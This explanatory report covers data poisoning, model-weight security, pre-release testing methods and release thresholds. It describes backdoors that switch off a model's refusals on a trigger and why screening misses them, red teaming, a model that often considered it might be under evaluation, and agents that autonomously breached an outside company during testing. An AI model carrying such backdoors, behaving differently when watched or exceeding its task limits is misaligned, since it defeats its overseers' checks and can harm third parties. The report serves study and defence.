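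The planted behaviour was harmless and easy to measure. A poisoned model was meant to write normally until a trigger phrase appeared, and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

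The team got a similar result with a more worrying behaviour when it fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the backdoor worked, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

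This attack might not work on a commercial chatbot. The largest model tested was small by frontier standards, and the planted behaviours were simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in initial training survives the later training that makes a model safe and helpful, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The team also did not try to get documents into a real company's dataset.

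Attackers may not find it hard to access the data, though. An earlier estimate is that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset, which is more than a thousand times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Would the recommended checks find 250 documents?

Reading samples of the data would almost certainly not reveal the poisoning. If the average document in the largest dataset were as long as the poisoned ones, about one document in 620,000 would be poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read almost 1.9 million for a 95% chance.

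Automated screening does better because it can cover every document. A filter that flags improbable text would probably have caught the poisoned documents in the main experiment, since they contained gibberish. It would have more trouble with fluent text that teaches a subtler behaviour. Souly and colleagues also cite research in which the training data never contained the attacker's intended response, so a filter looking for that response would find nothing.

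Hashes catch changes made after the developer collected the data, but a document that was already poisoned when collected still has a valid hash. Similarly, provenance records can show that a page came from a respectable site, but not that nobody had tampered with it.

Records of where training data came from are mainly useful after a developer has traced a backdoor to one document, because the developer can then find everything else from the same source. Defenders have some advantage here, because the attacker has to act first and the defender can examine both the data and the model afterwards. A developer that discarded its data or never recorded the sources loses most of that advantage.

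The recommended checks would therefore catch crude contamination and help with the clean-up, but a developer could run them all and still miss a careful attack. The profile came out more than a year before the study and sets no numerical standard for clean data. If NIST adds one, a percentage would be the wrong measure, because a dataset could be 99.99% clean and still contain far more than 250 poisoned documents.

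### What developers are expected to do with weights

In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to give access to unreleased model weights only to people whose jobs require it, to keep and use the weights in a secure environment, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. They agreed to make that programme consistent with how they protect their most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protected those secrets poorly could keep the promise without protecting its weights well.

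NIST's profile recommends that developers store model weights separately from training data, monitor the weights continuously and allow only indirect access to them. An engineer with indirect access can prompt the model or start a training run but cannot open or copy the weights file. The profile also suggests that developers consider preventing all human access to the weights.

The profile also recommends extra measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and air gaps (physical separation from outside networks). It does not specify how much risk warrants each measure, so one developer might use only encryption while another builds an isolated facility, and both could say they follow the profile.

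### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND tried to determine which attackers a given set of controls would stop. It interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from guessing passwords and bribery to military takeover. It then defined five levels of security, each including all the measures of the levels below it.

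| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Central storage, copy-resistant interfaces, an insider-threat programme |
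| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in production |

For SL5, RAND requires only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most such operations, which is a more modest aim than the table's heading suggests. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

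Compliance with NIST's general secure software framework is just one item on RAND's list for SL2, so the process described in the previous section is a small part of what it takes to stop even opportunistic hackers. RAND's list doesn't address insider threats until SL3, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

Limits on output rely on the difference in size between a frontier model's weights, which take up terabytes, and its answers, which are short. Over a connection that carries one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy one terabyte, and might well be noticed. Some of the experts considered this measure very useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights, and some said that security was impossible unless the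 number fell to the low tens.

Experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a determined major state. RAND presents its lists of security measures as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard. The lists are more than two years old and predate AI agents that can do much of an attacker's work. RAND's definitions of the attackers are probably less outdated.

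### What developers say about their own level

Outsiders have little information about companies' defences. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that this information is "not publicly stated anywhere" and offers a personal estimate instead. Companies have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, since a detailed account would help attackers.

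Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to maintaining or improving its "ASL-3" protections. Anthropic introduced these with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly to prevent the theft of weights, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, distinct from RAND's similarly named SL3, and also covers misuse by customers. An earlier version of the policy aimed its security measures at criminal groups, corporate spies and employees, but not at state programmes that specifically target the company, which is close to the scope of RAND's SL3.

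Anthropic recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of more capable model, those that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons and those that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

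That argument is stronger for pausing development than for protecting weights. Better security protects Anthropic's model whatever its competitors do. Competition still matters because, according to RAND, the measures at SL4 reduce productivity and convenience considerably more than those at lower levels. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first-listed author, argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). A company whose weights are stolen loses a product, but other people would bear much of the harm if the thief used them for an attack.

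Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research and keep central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including the company's own AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for preventing misaligned models from causing harm when used internally. Outside the company, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements for data centres.

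### What weight controls can and cannot protect

Separate storage and restricted access are meant to keep an intruder who breaks into another part of a company from reaching the model weights. Large companies use many outside products, some of which will have flaws that let intruders into systems such as payroll. Anthropic recommends that companies across the industry centrally control third-party applications and software updates to guard against opportunistic theft of weights.

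Even perfect protection of model weights would not protect the methods and know-how that make models better. Someone could record a meeting, and a person can give away some of this knowledge in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain such knowledge and proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting it. Know-how is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across documents, messages and people's memories, while weights can be kept in one guarded place. The voluntary commitments of 2023 specifically mention weights but contain no equivalent promise about methods.

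### Openly released models

Much of this guidance does not apply to a developer that publishes its weights. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The White House commitment covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and NIST recommends monitoring the confidentiality of weights only for closed models.

The developer of an open model still has reason to guard the weights before publication, because a theft would take away its control over their release. It also has the same reasons as other developers to check its training data. A poisoned open model could carry a backdoor into every product that other companies build on it.

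At release, authenticity becomes more important than secrecy, so hashes and digital signatures matter more than access controls. Booth and colleagues also want developers to track the origin of the model's components and explain its limitations. Companies that download the model are then responsible for scanning and testing it, like the company in the fine-tuning example.

Once a model's weights can be downloaded, its developer can no longer meet several other expectations. NIST recommends logging and analysing everything that goes into and comes out of a model, but the developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers. The developer also cannot withdraw a faulty model. It can publish a corrected version and ask users to switch, and a responsible bank might switch, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it would keep the old version.

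Publishing weights also has large benefits, so few people propose to treat every open release as a security failure. The debate intensified in July 2026 after reports that American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei was responding to accusations that Anthropic, which competes with the makers of free models, wanted a ban to protect its business.

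RAND similarly holds that the decision to publish a model should depend on whether its risks justify controlling access to it. This makes the tests done before release very important. They need to cover what the model could do after a hostile user had fine-tuned it to remove its refusals, since the developer cannot later restrict the copies already in circulation.

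## How developers are expected to test a model

Nearly every voluntary framework tells developers to test a model before release, but most explain how in only a sentence or two. The detailed advice comes from separate technical documents, some still drafts. Together they describe a process in which the developer chooses the risks to test for, picks a suitable test for each, fixes the conditions, runs the test, estimates how uncertain the result is and reports it.

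### Choosing the risks

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, lists 12 risks.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that the model states confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm or crime |
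| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal information |
| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources used in computing |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Unfair treatment of groups, overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Large-scale misinformation and disinformation |
| Information security | Help with cyberattacks, and attacks on the system itself |
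| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults |
| Value chain and component integration | Outside data or software of unclear origin or quality |

Testing the model helps with only some of these risks. Developers measure energy use with a meter and identify bought-in components from their own records. A test can show that a model reproduces pages of a novel, but a court decides whether the developer was allowed to train on it.

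The profile also contains just over 200 suggested actions. Most concern governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing or incident disclosure, because the public working group that informed the profile looked only at those subjects, according to the text reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. NIST suggests that developers check claims about a model's abilities with validated methods, avoid generalising from anecdotes, and use red teamers who did not help to build the same model. It warns that exams written for people are a poor guide to a model's abilities, since a model that passes a professional licensing exam may still be unable to do the job.

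NIST limited its list of 12 risks to those for which it saw evidence at the time, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The list therefore has no entry for agents that exceed their instructions, which had become a practical problem for testers by 2026. Developers who use the list today still have to add that risk.

Under Canada's code, developers should assess reasonably foreseeable harms, including those from malicious use, and test the system across a wide range of tasks and contexts before deployment. They should also benchmark its performance against recognised standards and test for biased output. The code lets developers decide how many tests to run and how difficult to make them, so two signatories could both comply after doing very different amounts of work.

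*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives organisations a method for testing the finished applications they build on language models. A draft from May 2025 focused on four common risks: invented answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Testing the finished application matters because connecting a model to other systems can create dangers that the model alone did not have, as with the banks' chatbot.

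### Automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Software sends each item to the model, records the answer and scores it using either an answer key or another language model. Benchmarks are relatively cheap to run, and anyone with the questions can repeat the test on another model.

NIST has published AI 800-2, draft guidance on running automated benchmark evaluations, and took comments on it until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It is the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of government testing institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network wrote it for third-party assessors,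 but a developer's own testers face the same problems.

The network wants testers to define what they are measuring before they choose a benchmark, and to explain why the benchmark measures it. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. NIST gives the example of a benchmark that measures how accurately a system answers maths problems, but that people describe as a measure of "mathematical reasoning". A model might answer well because it reasons well, or because it has seen many similar problems.

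If the questions themselves were in the training data, the score may be a poor measure of how the model handles new ones. This is called contamination, and the network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce it. NIST takes this approach in AITE, a programme it launched in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that AITE keeps its test data away from developers and begins with models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. However, outsiders cannot check a private test's questions for mistakes.

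Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the leading models all score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. A saturated benchmark can still help confirm that a new version has not become worse at something basic.

Even a good benchmark shows only how a model performs on similar tasks under test conditions, not what a determined attacker could obtain over a long conversation. The network also warns that automation leads testers to measure what a machine can easily score. Counting refusals is easier than judging whether they were sensible, so a developer may end up with precise figures on the less important question.

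### Red teaming

A typical red-teaming exercise starts with a goal, such as getting a chatbot to disclose another customer's address. The testers change tactics when one fails and record what works so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) gives red teaming more structure than most national texts do. It divides an exercise into planning and preparation, designing and carrying out attacks, and reporting the results with a plan for improvements. It also distinguishes tests by how much the red team knows about how the system works internally. A team with no inside knowledge resembles an outside attacker, while a team with full knowledge can usually find more vulnerabilities in the same time. Canada's code, by comparison, calls for developers to use red teaming to find vulnerabilities but does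 not explain how.

NIST's profile describes several kinds of red team. Members of the public may notice harms that specialists overlook. Specialists are needed where only an expert can tell whether an answer is dangerous, as in biology. AI systems can also help, usually by generating many attempts cheaply. According to the profile, the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise.

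One successful red-team attack proves that a model can fail, even if it performs well on benchmarks. An exercise that finds no failures is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because a better team or another week might have found one. The success rate is also hard to interpret. If red teamers break a customer-service chatbot in 30 of 100 attempts, that does not mean 30% of customers will receive a harmful answer, since customers mostly ask about their accounts.

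*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that red teaming and case-by-case audits still fall well short of systematic assessment. It calls for tests that give consistent results, remain valid outside the laboratory and are continually refined by evaluators. Developers can make red teaming more consistent by setting the goals, the time allowed and the team's level of access in advance. But following a script too closely removes the improvisation that makes red teaming useful.

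### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures whether access to a model helps people do a harmful task. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups and give one group access to the model. The other group uses whatever people would otherwise use, such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. Uplift studies differ from benchmarks, which may show that a model has the information needed for the task, and from red teaming, which may show that its safeguards fail.

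Researchers studying dangerous subjects use a harmless task that requires similar skills. This makes the study ethical, but it means they don't directly measure what they want to know. Volunteers also differ from real attackers, who may have more time, more money or a colleague with the right training.

On 24 November 2026, NIST's testing centre CAISSI published draft SP 2400-801 on how to run uplift studies, with comments open until 22 February. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which uses the new federal term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). Developers have no settled federal method for these studies until NIST finishes the text, although companies already use the results in release decisions.

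Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and found methodological problems at every stage. A randomised trial normally assumes that the treatment stays the same throughout, as a drug does, but AI models change quickly, and a company may replace the tested model before the study ends. The comparison group changes too, because people now have AI tools at home and are getting better at using them.

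The second problem can make the measured uplift too low. Suppose 40% of people succeed with a model and 20% without it. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses an equally good model, about 25% of that group will succeed, and the measured uplift will fall from 20 points to 15. Researchers can supervise participants to prevent this, but that is expensive in a study that lasts for weeks.

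Paskov and colleagues record remedies that include shared libraries of standard tasks and infrastructure that tracks versions. These would let researchers repeat an earlier study with a newer model, but would not make the volunteers more like attackers.

### Fixing the conditions

The same model can perform very differently on the same test depending on how the tester sets it up. An unclear prompt, too little time to reason or a missing tool can hide an ability that a user would discover within days. Capability elicitation is the testers' term for finding the right set-up.

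During elicitation, a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score rises may have found a prompt that suits only those questions. The network calls failure to guard against this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into separate sets. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning the set-up, and 20–30% for the final result. Testers should not look at the final set until they have finished tuning.

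With a benchmark of 200 questions, a tester might explore with four, tune with 146 and report the result on the other 50. Using separate questions for the result protects it from overfitting, but means it is based on only 50 questions. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more than the percentage.

Testers also need to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. With them on, a test of dangerous biology knowledge mostly measures how well the model refuses, so testers have to turn them off to measure what the model could contribute if someone got past the refusals. A developer that plans to publish the weights needs the result with safeguards off, for the reason given in the previous section. The network asks testers to document which version they tested and why.

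Testers comparing models should score them all the same way but need not give them all the same prompt. Using one prompt is fair for comparing how models respond to that prompt, but it may put some models at a disadvantage when testers want to measure the best each can do.

Finally, the tester has to know which model is running and how it is hosted. Two hosting companies may serve the same model with different limits on conversation length, or may compress its weights to save money. A faulty set-up can make a model seem less capable than it is. The network suggests first running a small trial to check whether the results roughly match published ones.

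### Running and grading the test

A full run can be expensive, so the network advises testers to start with a few items, check that the software records everything, and then increase the scale. They should keep the model's version, every setting, and the complete logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with the test environment. From an average score alone, testers could not tell, for example, that 20 answers marked wrong were correct but in the wrong format.

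Testers can also use logs to detect cheating. A model may find the answers online, come across a solution file left in the test environment, or disable the check it is supposed to pass. The network recommends limiting internet access and using AI systems to scan the logs at scale, with people checking a sample of the scanners' findings. It also recommends comparing AI graders' marks with human judgements.

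The way testers combine several attempts can greatly change the result. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a harmful task on each independent attempt, its average success rate is 10%, but the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is about 65%. The ten-attempt figure matters more if an attacker can try again, but the average may be more informative if one failed attempt would expose the attacker. Testers who report only one of these figures should explain why they chose it.

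### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the company tests 300 times whether its chatbot will reveal another customer's data, and it never does. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the chance of failure on each use is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

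Statisticians often use the shortcut 3/n, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Here it gives 3/300, or 1%. At ten million uses, that rate would mean 100,000 failures, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence rather than a prediction.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that the bound allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
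| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

Testing is also quite likely to produce no failures when the model has a real problem. If the true failure rate is one in a thousand, 300 trials would produce no failures about 74% of the time, while ten million uses would produce about 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the company wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, and the model responds the same way to all ten versions, the company effectively has 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every failure. A grader that misses half of them doubles the original bound from about 1% to about 2%.

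A further assumption is that the test questions are a fair sample of real use, and that the model and settings are the same as in real use. Running more trials does not help if the questions are unrepresentative. This assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy before release, because the developer does not yet know how people will use the product.

Developers cannot establish by random sampling alone that a very rare failure is rare enough. Red teamers can search directly for the conditions that cause it, and monitoring after release can catch some of what they miss, but neither method gives a simple percentage to report.

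### How uncertain a score is

NIST's AI 800-3 distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the specific questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Repeating the test reduces uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. It reduces uncertainty about generalised accuracy much less, because that uncertainty also depends on how many different questions the benchmark contains.

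If a model in the example above answers 40 of the 50 final questions correctly, it scores 80%. If the questions are treated as a random sample, the 95% margin of error for generalised accuracy is about 11 points either way. A second model that scored 85% on another sample of 50 might be no better.

Small uplift studies are even harder to interpret. Take a study with 30 people in each group, in which 12 succeed with the model (40%) and six without it (20%):

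- Difference: 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20
- Standard error: √(0.40 × 0.60/30 + 0.20 × 0.80/30) ≈ 0.115
- 95% interval: 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.115, or about −3 to 43 percentage points

The interval assumes random assignment, participants who work independently, and groups large enough for the normal approximation, which is rough with 30 people. It also does not account for participants who drop out or comparison-group members who secretly use AI.

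The study's results are consistent with the model making no difference and with it raising the success rate by 40 percentage points. A developer could accurately report "no statistically significant uplift" and still mislead its readers, because a study of this size would often miss a real doubling of the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 people in each group. Finding that many may be difficult for a task that requires laboratory training.

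### Reporting the result

A useful report lets another tester interpret the result and, if possible, repeat the work. The network asks testers to report the score and its uncertainty, the purpose of the test, and the settings, including those they tried and rejected. It considers preregistration best practice, which means writing down the methods and a draft of the report before starting work on the model. This makes it harder for testers to change the question after seeing an unwelcome result.

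In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency. It still accepts that evaluators should withhold sensitive material, such as weapons-related test questions and successful ways around safeguards, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains. Publishing this material could help attackers and contaminate later tests. However, a developer can give the same reason for withholding an embarrassing result, which makes such decisions difficult for readers to assess.

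Time and money also limit what testers can report. Evaluators are struggling with the pace of releases and the rising cost of computing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). France's evaluation institute recommends that evaluators first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. This is sensible advice for an evaluator with a fixed budget, but a developer that sets its own release date has less excuse for limited testing because it can delay the release.

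The network's document does not cover how to interpret the results. Whether a given score should delay a release depends on risk thresholds, which developers are supposed to set in advance.

### Models that suspect a test

This testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which by 2026 had become doubtful for some tests. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

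The figure covers only one model in one set of tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is. By itself, the figure does not show that suspecting a test made the model behave better, or how often the model would suspect one during ordinary work. If it did so almost as often, its behaviour in tests might still be a fair guide to its behaviour outside them.

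The figure still weakens a finding of no misconduct. If a model avoids misconduct in a thousand scenarios that it believes are tests, the developer has learned only how it behaves when it suspects it is being watched. Three million such trials would have the same weakness, because none would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

The network expects testers to report any statement by a model that it suspects it is being tested, and to discuss how that suspicion might affect the result. It adds that the absence of such statements is weak evidence that the model is unaware, and that measuring unspoken awareness is still an open research problem. More realistic tests should help, but models will be harder to fool as they get better at noticing details. Developers can also compare test results with logs from real use, though a new model has no such logs until people start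 using it.

### Containing the test

The other limit that emerged in 2026 was that the tests themselves can be unsafe. Axios reported that in July, during safety testing, OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was meant to find dangerous behaviour before release, but it harmed a company that had no part in it. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their tests.

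Older guidance contains little about the risk that a test will itself cause harm. AI 600-1 was written mainly for systems that produce content, and a chatbot's bad answer during a test harms nobody beyond the testers. An agent that can run code and use a network may do real damage during the test.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA makes containment a separate expectation. It covers what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Following an attacker's hidden instructions does not count, because someone instructed the agent. The guidance also covers near-misses, which can expose a weak control before the weakness causes harm.

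Testers should give an agent only the access its task requires, state the limits of the task clearly, and be able to stop the agent quickly. They should restrict and monitor any connection to outside networks. The agencies tell them to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, so an instruction to stay inside the test environment is not enough. Developers should also test the containment before relying on it. After an incident, they should check and strengthen it before letting the agent resume. Under the guidance, they should also coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

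These measures can conflict with the rest of the advice on testing. To learn the most that a model can do, testers may switch off its safeguards and give it good tools, which makes the tested version more dangerous than the one customers will receive. Cutting it off from the internet reduces the danger, but also makes the test less realistic and may give the model another cue that it is being tested. For tests of cyber capabilities, where an escape could harm people who never agreed to take part, developers should generally accept the less realistic test.

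## How test results are meant to decide a release

Under voluntary frameworks, developers use risk thresholds to help decide whether to release a model, because test results alone do not settle the question. The developer relies on its own judgement at every step. It sets the threshold in advance, as a level of capability or risk that requires stronger safeguards or a halt, and then tests the model against it. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer judges whether safeguards reduce the risk enough, then releases the model, releases it to a limited group, delays it or stops work on it.

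### The promise made at Seoul

Each company that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, and the steps it would take to stay below them, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies were to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

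The promise to halt goes further than the White House commitments of 2023, in which no company agreed to withhold a model. But each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, so one that set its thresholds very high could keep the promise without ever delaying a release.

Governments could remove that discretion by setting the thresholds themselves. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The nations only promised to work on these thresholds, so the companies' own remained in use.

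### Matching safeguards to risk

NIST's draft guidance AI 800-1 has more detail on what should happen between a test and a release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025, and NIST took comments on it until 15 March (NIST, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*).

Under the draft, before training a model, the developer forecasts what it will be able to do, using similar models already in use as a guide, and lists who might misuse those abilities and how. It then decides which safeguards each ability would require. After testing the model, the developer applies safeguards in proportion to the risk and estimates the risk that remains. If it cannot manage that risk adequately, it should consider changing or delaying the release, for example by adding safeguards, taking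 more time to measure the risk, or giving the model to fewer people.

The draft also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk the developer estimates and the most it would accept. Attackers keep learning after a release, so a model that seems acceptable at launch may be less so six months later. The margin should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain.

AI 800-1 sets no threshold for acceptable risk. Developers compare the risk with their own "organizational risk tolerances", which can change if, for example, they come to expect larger benefits from the model. A developer could therefore accept more risk from a more useful product and still follow the guidance. The developer should at least document why it found the risk acceptable, which would give an assessor some reasoning to examine.

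The draft measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This is sensible, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But each company's release also makes the next company's model look less risky. If several developers use this measure, the total risk can rise substantially without any of them exceeding a risk limit.

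AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse, so it does not address a model that deceives its developer or exceeds its instructions when nobody is trying to misuse it. That kind of behavior was the problem in the most prominent release decision of 2026.

### A threshold meets an uncertain result

Suppose a developer decides in advance to restrict any model that raises novices' success at a sensitive task by 15 percentage points or more. It then runs the uplift study from the previous section, with 30 people in each group, and measures a rise of 20 points with a 95% interval from about −3 to 43.

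The measured rise is above the 15-point threshold, but the interval extends far to both sides of it. Unless the rule states which figure counts, it allows a cautious developer to restrict the model and also allows a developer in a hurry to say that the study has not shown a rise of 15 points.

A developer that wanted a margin of safety could require the top of the interval to be below 15 points. This study could hardly have met that standard. Even if the model had appeared to make no difference, with six people succeeding in each group, the top of the interval would have been about 20 points. At the same success rates, getting it below 15 would take about 55 people in each group. The usefulness of a threshold therefore depends on the study that tests it, including the study's size, which the developer also chooses.

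Judging the safeguards is no easier, because a filter that is adequate in one product could be nearly useless in another. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in testing. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one request through. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, unless the attacker opens new accounts.

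### Two thresholds for automated AI research

Leading developers define their thresholds differently even for the same risk, such as the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI progress until safety work can no longer keep pace.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High for AI self-improvement if its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model can reach Critical by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that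 pace for several months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets a single threshold that can be reached in two ways. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The threshold is also reached if the company comes to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely if the trend continues.

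Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit of it, a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so the doubled rate is an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold. The baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

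The two companies' announcements are hard to compare because their thresholds differ. OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model assists researchers, while Anthropic's second route concerns the overall speed of progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold also concerns speed, but it is set at five times the earlier rate, while Anthropic's is set at twice. A customer who reads that only one company has crossed its threshold cannot tell which has the more capable model.

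At both companies, executives decide on releases. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body Anthropic set up. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must explicitly approve it.

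### The safeguards expected at release

The table lists the main safeguards and the voluntary texts that call for them.

| Safeguard | How it works | Texts that call for it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | AI 800-1, as an example |
| Input and output filters | Separate software checks prompts and answers, and blocks dangerous ones | AI 800-1, as an example |
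| Staged access | A small or vetted group gets the model first | AI 800-1, as an example |
| Content labelling | A watermark or record of origin identifies AI-generated material | White House commitments, Hiroshima code, Canada's code |
| Public documentation | A report describes the model's abilities, limits and test results | White House commitments, Hiroshima code, AI 800-1 |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for misuse and new weaknesses after release | Hiroshima code, AI 800-1, Canada's code |
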